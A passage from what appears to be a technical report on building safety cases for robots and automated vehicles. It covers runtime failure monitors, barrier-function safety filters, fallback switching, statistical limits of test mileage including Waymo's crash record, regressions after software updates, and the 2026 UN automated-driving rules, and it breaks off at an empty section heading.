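When failures are rare, a larger share of a monitor's alarms are false. Suppose the warehouse VLA fails 20 of every 1,000 picks, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures but also stops 4% of the picks that would have succeeded. It will stop 18 bad picks and about 39 good ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. Staff who have to restart the robot each time may start doing so without checking it first.

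The attention monitor mostly missed failures in which the VLA attended to the right object but fumbled it. It is also too slow to prevent a collision. It ignores the first two seconds of a run and then requires three seconds of deviation, so it cannot stop the robot before the five-second mark. Its median stopping times were between 5 and 12 seconds into a 20-second run, whereas the warehouse robot may have less than half a second to detect a person. Such a monitor could support a claim that the robot seldom drops or misplaces bins, but a claim that it does not hit people would need a faster monitor.

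### When conditions change

Monitors trained on a policy's activations can stop working when the task or policy changes. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms (*Streaming Failure Forecasting*, 2026). A monitor had an AUROC of 0.62 on the task it was trained on. After a switch to another task or another version of the policy, the AUROC fell to 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adjusting the alarm threshold would not fix this, because the monitor barely ranked failures above successes.

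Refitting the monitor's last layer after every run, using only whether the run had succeeded, improved the score after the switch to 0.656. Before anything had changed, this version did slightly worse than the frozen monitor. In simulation, it kept false alarms near the 10% target under most changes, but they rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. Someone also has to tell the monitor how each run ended. If the monitor keeps learning in the warehouse, the version in use is no longer the one an assessor examined, so the safety case also has to argue that the updating procedure is safe.

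Jadhav and colleagues also found a testing flaw that can make a monitor look better than it is. In one set of simulated tasks, every failed run lasted until the time limit, while successful runs ended early. A monitor that used only elapsed time caught every failure with about 10% false alarms. When they scored it only up to the time of the quickest success, its AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance.

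A monitor may raise an alarm without identifying what kind of failure is coming. This matters if the robot should respond differently to a slipping bin and a blocked path. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), the monitor classified the failure correctly in about 17% to 30% of cases on unseen simulated tests, where guessing would give 14%. On unseen real-robot tests, it was correct in 13% to 22% of cases, where guessing would give 20%. The fallback therefore has to suit any failure the alarm might signal.

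### What the inside of a driving policy adds

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained a small probe on the activations of three end-to-end driving policies, one of them VAD, to predict collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route within the next two seconds in the CARLA simulator. With false alarms on at most 5% of uneventful frames, the probe warned of 50%, 73% and 71% of these failures, respectively. The average warning time was 0.7, 1.1 and 1.2 seconds, counting missed failures as zero, which implies an average of roughly 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for the failures it caught.

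A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs 2 seconds to stop. With 1.4 seconds of warning, it could slow by about 35 km/h if it braked at once, which could make a collision much less severe. But a false-alarm rate of 5% of frames amounts to three minutes in every hour of uneventful driving, so a car that braked hard at each alarm would be dangerous in traffic.

Even these results are somewhat optimistic, because Liang and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds on the same routes they used for the test. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, a simpler monitor that checked only for abrupt changes in the car's recent plans and controls caught 60% of failures on one of the policies, DriveTransformer, compared with 44% for the probe.

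Advani and colleagues tested more directly whether a monitor needs access to the network's internals. The task was to predict when VAD's planned path would deviate from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor trained on VAD's internal planning features had an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and VAD's planned path had an AUROC of 0.924. Adding the internal features to the second monitor did not measurably improve it. For LaneSegNet, too, a monitor that used the finished lane map did better than one that used the activations.

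The result weakens the claim that activations give end-to-end policies an advantage in monitoring. It also suggests that a monitor works almost as well when a supplier keeps the network's internals secret. However, departing from a human's path is often harmless. When Advani and colleagues instead tested how well monitors predicted which plans would pass within a metre of another road user, both kinds scored only about 0.70. High overall scores can also hide poor performance in hard cases. Monitors scored well at predicting when VAD would head in the wrong direction mainly because they detected that the car was turning. Among sharp turns, where most of these errors occurred, their predictions were close to chance.

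Some driving VLAs also describe their intended manoeuvre in text, which a monitor could compare with the planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) makes this comparison. Such a check could catch a path that continues when the text describes a stop, but it would miss a red light misread as green if the text and the path both follow from that error.

### Safety filters and the control barrier condition

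A safety filter changes dangerous actions rather than predicting failures. It works the same way whether the action comes from a planner or a VLA, because it needs only the command, the positions of people and obstacles, and a model of how the robot moves.

Many filters use a control barrier function, written *h*, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter allows a command only if

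d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. The further the robot is from the edge, the faster it may approach it, and at the edge it may not approach at all. If a requested command breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

Suppose the warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. Then *h* = *d* − 0.5, where *d* is the distance between them in metres. When the robot approaches at speed *v*, *h* shrinks at that speed, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α(*d* − 0.5). With α = 2 per second, a robot 1 metre away may approach at 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre per second. If the VLA outputs a speed of 1.5, the filter cuts it to 1. A tenth of a second later, the robot is 0.9 metres away and the limit has fallen to 0.8. If the robot keeps to the limit, it can approach the 0.5-metre line but never crosses it.

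A robot can follow the limit only if it can brake hard enough. When the warehouse robot is moving at 1 metre per second, this limit falls by 2 metres per second every second, but the robot can slow by only 1.5. To follow the limit down from its full speed of 1.5 metres per second, it would need an α of at most 1 and would have to start slowing 2 metres away. Even these figures ignore the 0.3-second delay before the brakes act. A proof that the filter is safe therefore depends on the accuracy of its model of the robot.

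The person may also be moving. If they walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, then with α = 2 the robot has to back away at 0.5 metres per second to satisfy the condition. If a rack behind the robot blocks its retreat, no command can satisfy the condition.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built a filter that accounts for braking and human movement. ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots, and one method it allows is slowing or stopping the robot to keep a protective distance from people. In this filter, *h* is the smallest distance there would be between the robot and the person if the robot began an emergency stop now, minus a fixed 25-centimetre margin. The filter predicts that distance using the person's measured speed and acceleration, and recalculates it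 500 times a second.

A conventional industrial speed limiter assumes that the person keeps walking at a constant speed. In a simulated shift of just over four hours, based on recorded human movements, a robot with this limiter completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. With the new filter, the robot completed 789 laps because it could slow down or move slightly aside instead of stopping. But it reached 93% of its intended positions, compared with all of them under the conventional limiter. With another version of the filter, it completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the positions because it swerved too far.

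In tests with a real arm, the guarantee did not always hold. When somebody moved quickly towards the robot, *h* sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm could not reverse instantly. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, which would lose some of the gain in speed. The software also failed to find a command in time in 0.0004% of its calculations, or about seven times an hour at 500 calculations a second, and reused the previous command. Reusing a command for two thousandths of a second is probably harmless, but the safety case has to show that such failures don't happen many times in a row.

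### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

In the Simplex pattern, a version of the doer-checker pattern, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup controller when danger is close, rather than adjusting each command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

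The monitor must switch to the fallback before the robot reaches a state from which the fallback cannot succeed, which may be well before anything looks wrong. The warehouse robot at full speed needs 3.15 metres to stop before touching a person walking towards it. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the gap can shrink by 30 centimetres between checks. At 3.3 metres, braking would still work, but by the next check the robot could no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to switch whenever the gap is less than 3.45 metres. If it took a second to detect the danger, it would need another 3 metres.

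*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often alarms come too late. The controller, for a small simulated car, was an explicit planner. At every step it solves an optimisation problem in which keeping clear of each obstacle is a constraint. The solution includes a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how hard that constraint is to satisfy. In a simple braking case, if the task calls for speeding up by 0.5 m/s² and safety requires slowing by 1 m/s², the multiplier is 1.5. For an obstacle a metre away, the multiplier is zero when the car is parked and large when the car is moving fast towards it.

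In 2,000 scenarios with crossing traffic, the car had 309 collisions that it could still have avoided by braking after the scenario began. An alarm based on the multipliers sounded in time for 69% of them, meaning at least a tenth of a second before the last moment when braking would work. A set of 15 alarms based on distance, time to collision and similar measures sounded in time for 47%. Chahine and colleagues reran the 85 collisions that only the multiplier alarm had caught in time, with the car braking fully at the alarm, and the car avoided 82 of them. They have not yet compared this with braking at other moments, so part of the benefit may come from braking early.

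In 78 collisions, an alarm sounded but neither kind came in time. The best alarm typically missed the deadline by only 0.05 seconds. A test that counted any alarm before impact as a success would have scored the monitors far too highly. Delay also made the driving worse. When the researchers delayed every measurement by a tenth of a second, the number of collisions that braking could have prevented rose from 309 to 969.

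The multipliers are an advantage of planners with written constraints, because a VLA does not solve a constrained optimization problem and so has no equivalent number to monitor. Studies of VLA monitors rarely report whether warnings came early enough to act on. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) measures how much of the run has passed before the first alarm, and *FailureSpot* (2026) compares the time of the alarm with the moment the failure began. Neither measure shows whether a fallback could still have succeeded. Jadhav and colleagues note the same limitation in their own early alarms.

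The ordinary Simplex pattern also requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. On a robot, the backup controller could plan, before each proposed movement, how to reach a safe state from where that movement would end. If the movement and the backup plan both pass a check, the robot makes the movement and stores the plan. If not, it carries out the plan it stored one step earlier. The robot therefore always has a checked plan for reaching a safe state, even if the backup controller is itself a neural network that sometimes proposes something unsafe.

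Mehmood and colleagues proved that the architecture is safe and demonstrated it on groups of robots and simulated F-16 aircraft. The proof depends on the check correctly predicting where everything will go. The warehouse robot gains little from this version because its fallback is to brake. A household robot that has to put something down before it can safely stop could benefit more.

### Hot pans, lamp cords and modular guardrails

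*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots run by foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, will meet many hazards that a distance limit does not account for, such as the heat of a pan. Training the model to behave safely helps, but if the training fails, nothing else stops the robot. A physical filter can prevent collisions but cannot recognize when a robot is handing someone a knife dangerously. A language model can recognize this but is too slow to prevent a collision. The paper concludes that robots need several safeguards outside the model that the model cannot bypass.

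One proposed design has a monitoring layer that assesses risk, a decision gate that rejects inappropriate plans, and an action gate that limits or alters motor commands. The safeguards should share no parameters or training objectives with the model, and as little training data as possible. Each should also have its own job and a defined interface, so that engineers can test and replace it separately. The robot's controller can still be a single VLA, because the modular safety argument in effect applies to the guardrail instead.

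The argument for a separate guardrail is strong, but the argument that it must be modular is weaker. Kim and colleagues object that a single learned guardrail would be fragile in new situations and would have few examples of catastrophes to learn from. A decision gate built on a foundation model has the same problems. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may share training data, so the gate could make the same mistake as the robot. They give worked examples but no experiments comparing a modular guardrail with a single learned one.

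Sinha and colleagues see guardrails as a last layer that complements safer data, training and hardware, but warn that layers that represent the world differently or run at different speeds can together do something unsafe that neither would do alone. A guardrail for a robot that can attempt any household task may also have to cover an equally broad range of dangers. It would then no longer be the short, checkable program that made the doer-checker argument attractive.

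Kim and colleagues' main example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. In their design, the monitoring layer instead increases the distance the robot must keep around the child from 0.3 to 1.0 metres, and the action gate slows the robot and steers it to a counter further away. The two gates have to be coordinated, because the decision gate should approve the plan only if the action gate can keep the larger distance.

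Keeping the pan at least 1 metre from the child does not prevent burns if the pan passes overhead. A robot could carry it 1.2 metres above a child lying on the floor without breaking the limit, and hot oil could still fall on the child. Oil spilled from a height of 1 metre takes about 0.45 seconds to reach the floor. If the pan is moving at 0.5 metres per second and the child can run at 1.5, they can close 0.9 metres in that time. The filter could therefore keep them at least 0.9 metres apart horizontally, whatever the difference in height. A barrier function can enforce this as easily as any other distance.

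The hard part is determining when the rule applies. The system has to recognise the child and either detect that the pan is hot or have a record that it has just come off the stove. In a modular stack, designers could add a "hot" field to the object list if they anticipated the need for it. With a single VLA, the guardrail has to infer from the images and its own memory that the pan is hot.

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment that separates errors in setting a safety boundary from errors in enforcing it. A walking robot inferred safety rules from camera images and enforced the resulting boundaries. All its failures in 30 trials came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. Thirty trials is a small sample, but the result fits the pan example.

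For any safeguard, Tsai and colleagues ask whether its rule is still right for the current situation and whether the robot can still obey it. If a robot is holding a hot pan and every counter is full, the rule may still be right but impossible to obey. The monitor then has to intervene before the robot picks up the pan, since stopping later would leave the robot holding it.

Tsai and colleagues' other main example is a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord is looped through the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can keep well clear of the pitcher and still pull it off the table. They suggest testing the robot twice, changing only the path of the cord. If the robot moves the lamp the same way both times, its safeguards have not detected the danger, even if the pitcher happens to stay on the table.

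## How much testing supports a claim about the whole system

Two trials can reveal that a household robot ignores a looped lamp cord, but a safety case also has to estimate how often the robot will hurt someone. Some supporters of end-to-end policies would measure this rate directly. They argue that if a fleet covers enough distance with few enough injuries, it doesn't matter whether one network or five modules controlled the robots. Supporters of modular stacks reply that the worst harms are too rare to measure before release, and that each software update makes earlier measurements less relevant.

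### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has the same small chance *p* of hitting somebody in every hour of work. The chance that it works for *n* hours without hitting anybody is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*). To find the largest *p* that is still plausible after a clean record, engineers set this chance to 5%:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After *n* hours with no strikes, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

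The warehouse robot's target is at most one strike per million hours, so supporting the claim that it meets this target takes three million hours without a strike. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would take about four years. Since the robot meets roughly one person an hour, engineers could instead run three million trials with a dummy. With each running one trial a minute, 25 test rigs would finish in under three months. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that whole-system testing may be enough where developers can automate it like this. The trials would still have to match the mix of encounters in a real warehouse.

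In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The calculation used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND's abstract, quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", because existing fleets would need decades or centuries to drive enough miles.

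The distance has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* reports a US rate of 1.10 for 2025, which gives 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million. But fleets have grown much faster than RAND assumed, and Waymo alone had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

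The rule of three applies only if nobody has died. Each death increases the distance needed to show a rate below 1.10:

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate after *n* miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 572 million |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 956 million |

### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, which estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. A peer-reviewed study using this approach, *Comparison of Waymo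 Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They treat the human benchmark as exact, so they account for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark.

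Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are unreported and missing from police records, and this estimate may be wrong. Without a correction for those crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The figure in the top row is more sensitive to errors because it is based on three crashes, and Waymo marks a crash's status as unknown if it can't obtain the police report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

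The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all counted crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

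Critics also question what the comparison measures, and Zipper (2026) interviewed several of them for *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark partly addresses this, but then the table provides no evidence about freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes. Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so there is often nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that empty miles still made up nearly half of the total in the third quarter of 2026.

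Waymo replies that its figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy even when a car is empty. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain little of the difference. Another critic, Missy Cummings of George Mason University, wants Waymo to disclose how much its remote staff help the cars. Their help doesn't make the crash counts wrong, but it means the counts support a claim about the whole service, including its staff, more strongly than a claim about the software alone.

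### Why the record does not settle the death rate

Zipper reports that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes, without being directly responsible for either, after about 127 million miles. From these figures, Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculates a higher death rate per mile than that of US drivers, who average one death per 80 million miles or so. But with only two deaths, the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, so Waymo's true rate could be far lower or far higher than that of human drivers.

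The division also mixes two units, crashes and crashed vehicles. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, the national statistics show one crash in 200 miles. If a robotaxi travels 100 miles and hits a human-driven car, the company's record shows one crash in 100 miles, although the robotaxi crashes no more often. Waymo avoids this mismatch by counting crashed vehicles for both human drivers and robotaxis. Raifman's figure lacks this adjustment, which biases it against Waymo.

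With so few deaths, a single crash can decide the result. A report from Hunter College in New York found that Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. According to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), one crash accounted for a third of the statistical case. In that crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars, one of which bumped an empty Waymo. Without that crash, the ratio would be about 1.0, although a fair comparison would also remove similar crashes from the ride-hail figures. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Counting every such death avoids arguments about fault but includes deaths that no controller could have prevented.

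Even if Waymo had no more deaths after those 127 million miles, two deaths in 271 million miles by the end of June 2026 would only show that its death rate is below about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the national average. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles, which seems about right for a fleet twice as safe as human drivers. Such a fleet would have about 11 deaths in 2 billion miles, putting the upper bound on its rate at 0.91 per 100 million miles, below the national rate. At 1 billion miles, it would have five or six deaths, and the upper bound could be above or below the national rate.

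### After an update

Waymo drove its 271 million miles with many versions of its software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad release could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight. Waymo defends pooling these miles by arguing that smaller samples have less statistical power, that researchers have long grouped different versions of other safety systems, and that recent miles make up most of the total.

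If the mileage count restarted with each software release, claims about injuries could be tested much sooner than claims about deaths. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March and added roughly 50 million in the next three months. If one release had driven all 50 million without a death, the rule of three would show only that its death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the national average. Injury crashes are much more common. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have about three at its usual rate, compared with 15 at the human benchmark rate. It could therefore detect a release that drove no better than an average person within a week or two. People would be injured in that time, so it makes sense to try a release on a few cars first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle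 Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys in stages as evidence of safe operation builds up.

If most of the system is the same, the old test miles should count as evidence, but not in full. Statisticians have looked for ways to give them partial credit. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs held before the test, such as how likely the design is to meet its safety goal, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs.

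*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this to a new version B that follows an old version A. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, all of A's failure-free miles count for B. If the assessor is only 80% sure, B may need a great deal of testing of its own, even after A has driven 69 million miles without a death, because A's miles provide very little evidence about how bad B is if it is worse.

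A simplified calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose A's record is so good that B would almost never kill anybody if it is no worse than A. The assessor allows a 20% chance that B is worse, and in that case assumes a death rate equal to the human one. After *n* miles without a death, the remaining doubt is

P(B is worse) = 0.2e^(−*pn*) / (0.2e^(−*pn*) + 0.8)

With *p* at 1.10 per 100 million miles, the doubt falls to 5% after about 142 million miles, roughly half of the 273 million that B would need without the old evidence. If the assessor had been 95% sure from the start, B would need no new miles.

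How much the old miles help therefore depends on the reason for being 80% or 95% sure, which crash counts cannot provide. That reason has to come from knowing what changed and what the change could affect, so the controller's internals matter even to someone who wants to judge it only by its behaviour. The same applies if the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that stays in one city but meets a different mix of rain, darkness and glare as the seasons change.

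### What each design can reuse

In the earlier example, the modular warehouse robot needed tests under 30 combinations of conditions for its detector and 80 for its planner, while the VLA needed tests under 2,400 for the whole policy. If engineers replace the detector, they repeat its 30 tests, keep the planner's 80 results, and run some trials of the complete robot. If they retrain the VLA, any of the 2,400 results may have changed.

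The planner's earlier test results remain valid only if its inputs stay within the range that engineers tested. Suppose they tested it with people up to 30 centimetres from their reported positions. A new detector might halve the typical error but sometimes report one person as two people standing side by side. If engineers never tested the planner with this kind of error, nobody knows whether the robot will brake or drive between the two reported people. Engineers can look for such errors when they compare the old and new detectors on stored recordings.

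If a guarantee covers every permitted input to the planner, it still holds when a new detector's outputs stay within the permitted range, but the planner's failure rate can change because it depends on how often each input occurs. If the planner mishandles one crowded scene in 1,000 and the new detector reports crowds ten times as often, the same planner will produce ten times as many failures in crowded scenes over the same operating time.

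Learned interfaces make reuse harder. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies driving systems whose later parts use a perception network's internal numbers as input. When developers update that network, the numbers change meaning and the later parts no longer work properly with them. Developers can retrain or fine-tune everything downstream, or they can "stitch" the parts with a small layer that converts the new numbers into something like the old ones. Stitching leaves the driving policy unchanged, which makes old tests of it more relevant, but the whole system still needs new driving tests because the conversion is approximate.

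### What retraining breaks

Published tests on driving networks show that retraining can damage behaviour that worked before. *ContinualDrive* (2026) measures the effect of repeatedly updating a learned driving planner. In one run of plain fine-tuning, the planner failed 19 test cases that it had previously passed and passed only four that it had previously failed, a net fall of 27 percentage points. The other two runs had net falls of 18 and 23 points. Replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones, reduced the falls to between 2 and 11 points, small enough to be due to chance.

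In the run with the smallest of those falls, the planner passed eight cases it used to fail and failed nine it used to pass, so its average barely changed. Researchers call each of those new failures a negative flip, which *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) defines as a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. For a safety case, a developer should list every negative flip and judge how dangerous it is.

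Engineers would save a lot of work if they could predict the flips and retest only those cases. In language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that flips were not simply the questions that were hardest for the old model, and that the best predictor depended on the type of task. Robots may differ, but a developer who retests only the difficult scenes risks missing flips in the others.

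There is less evidence from public roads. Cummings suggested that a flawed update might explain why Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses. According to Zipper, Waymo did not address the suggestion directly but said that every major update goes through rigorous testing and a readiness review.

### When simulated miles count

Developers can't repeat millions of road miles for each update, so they repeat simulated miles instead. In open-loop simulation, they feed recorded data to the new software, but its decisions don't affect what happens next. Suppose a woman in a recording walks round the left side of the warehouse robot. If the new version also moves left, the recorded woman walks through it. In closed-loop simulation, the simulated woman stops or changes direction in response to the robot's movement.

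Open-loop tests, which replay recorded data, work well for a detector because the correct detections in a recording don't depend on what the robot decides. They are much less useful for a planner or an end-to-end policy, whose decisions would change what happens next. A modular stack can therefore get more of its evidence from recordings, which are cheap and realistic.

Even closed-loop tests can make a worse controller look better if developers count only collisions. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a driving model called LAW in scenes where pedestrians step out. At first, LAW hit no pedestrians, mainly because it stalled, and it completed no scenes safely. After more training, it completed some scenes but hit pedestrians in 1.8% of tests.

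For a simulator to be credible, its vehicle has to brake like the real one, its images have to cause the same mistakes as real images, and its simulated people have to react as real people do. Developers can test these by using the simulator to predict the results of real trials before running them. But if it correctly predicts the outcomes of all 100 trials, the rule of three gives only 95% confidence that it is wrong less than 3% of the time, which is far too loose a bound to support a claim about one strike in a million encounters. Comparing measurements, such as stopping distances and the moment of first detection, reveals small errors that a pass-or-fail result would hide.

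A simulator can also leave out a hazard entirely. If a fleet drives 30 billion simulated miles without a death, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01 deaths per 100 million simulated miles. But if the simulator omits a kind of accident that kills one person in every 500 million real miles, the real rate is at least 0.2 per 100 million miles, 20 times that bound. Driving more miles in the same simulator would not reveal the missing hazard.

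Simulation can provide evidence about deaths that road mileage can't yet give. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but no evidence about mistakes that people don't make, such as losing a pedestrian's past positions because her label changed.

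### One model as driver, simulator and critic

Waymo adapts its foundation model into three large "teacher" networks, one each for the driver, the simulator and the Critic, then trains smaller "student" networks to copy them. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings. Waymo generates better alternatives, retrains the driver on them and tests the result in the simulator, where the Critic checks that the problem is gone.

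If the foundation model doesn't distinguish a person lying in the road from a bag of rubbish, the driver might steer too close, the Critic might not flag the error, and the simulator might never generate a person lying down. Adapting the networks for different tasks could remove some of these shared gaps, but isn't guaranteed to.

Repeated repair can make such gaps harder to see. Suppose the driver makes 100 kinds of mistake and the Critic can detect 90 of them. After Waymo has fixed those 90, the Critic detects none, although ten kinds remain. The driver is much better, but the Critic's results overstate the improvement, since they show a 100% reduction when the true reduction is 90%.

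Waymo argues that a separate Critic keeps the driver from "grading its own homework". Because the model's outputs are readable, Waymo can also check some results against physics without relying on the Critic. Human experts review the difficult cases, and riders and local communities report problems. Waymo also argues that driverless miles reveal situations that simulation would miss.

The last two points are the strongest reply, because rider complaints and injury reports do not depend on the foundation model. A shared blind spot would show up in the crash record if it often injured people, but might not if it rarely did. For example, a car that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody.

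Waymo could use those outside reports to measure the Critic. If riders, police and schools reported 200 driving errors and the Critic had already flagged 180 of them, its miss rate on those errors would be 10%. Its miss rate across all errors could be higher, because people also overlook some of the errors the Critic misses, but the estimate would not depend on the foundation model. Waymo has not published such a figure.

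## How vehicle law and standards treat the two designs

The main vehicle laws mostly regulate how the vehicle behaves and how its maker works. None of them requires driving software to have separate modules or forbids a single network. Engineering standards are less neutral, because the most established of them, ISO 26262, is much easier to apply to software that people have divided into parts.

### The UN rules of June 2026

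The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). The rules have two versions with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Authorities there approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also covers the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the GTR as a non-binding template, which each country may choose to turn into law.

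Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both versions require a safety case to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the draft GTR, the maker has to identify the hazards, explain how it has reduced them, and show that it has tested the system for its intended use. It also has to describe the operational design domain (ODD), including geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather and lighting. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, lists a June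 amendment to the GTR in *ADS* (2026). Under the amendment, the maker has to describe how each feature responds to a failure, whether by a fallback, redundancy, a diversity of systems, or switching off automated functions.

Besides preparing this document, the maker must run a safety management system, with internal and external audits, that starts in development and continues after the vehicles are on the road. The maker must also test the vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and document what each simulator can't reproduce. An authority may demand demonstrations or further tests. Once the vehicles are in use, the maker must monitor them and investigate and report safety-relevant events. Each vehicle also carries a data recorder.

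The rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley found that the draft GTR sets no numerical performance requirements and does not require a specific technology. MEMA (2026), which represents parts suppliers, welcomed this because it leaves companies free to use different computer architectures.

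On paper, the draft suits an end-to-end maker well. It requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", and a maker can support this claim about the whole vehicle without dividing the network into parts. The draft also requires a vehicle to stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move, whatever kind of software is driving. That clause would have applied directly to the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

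### Where a single network has more to prove

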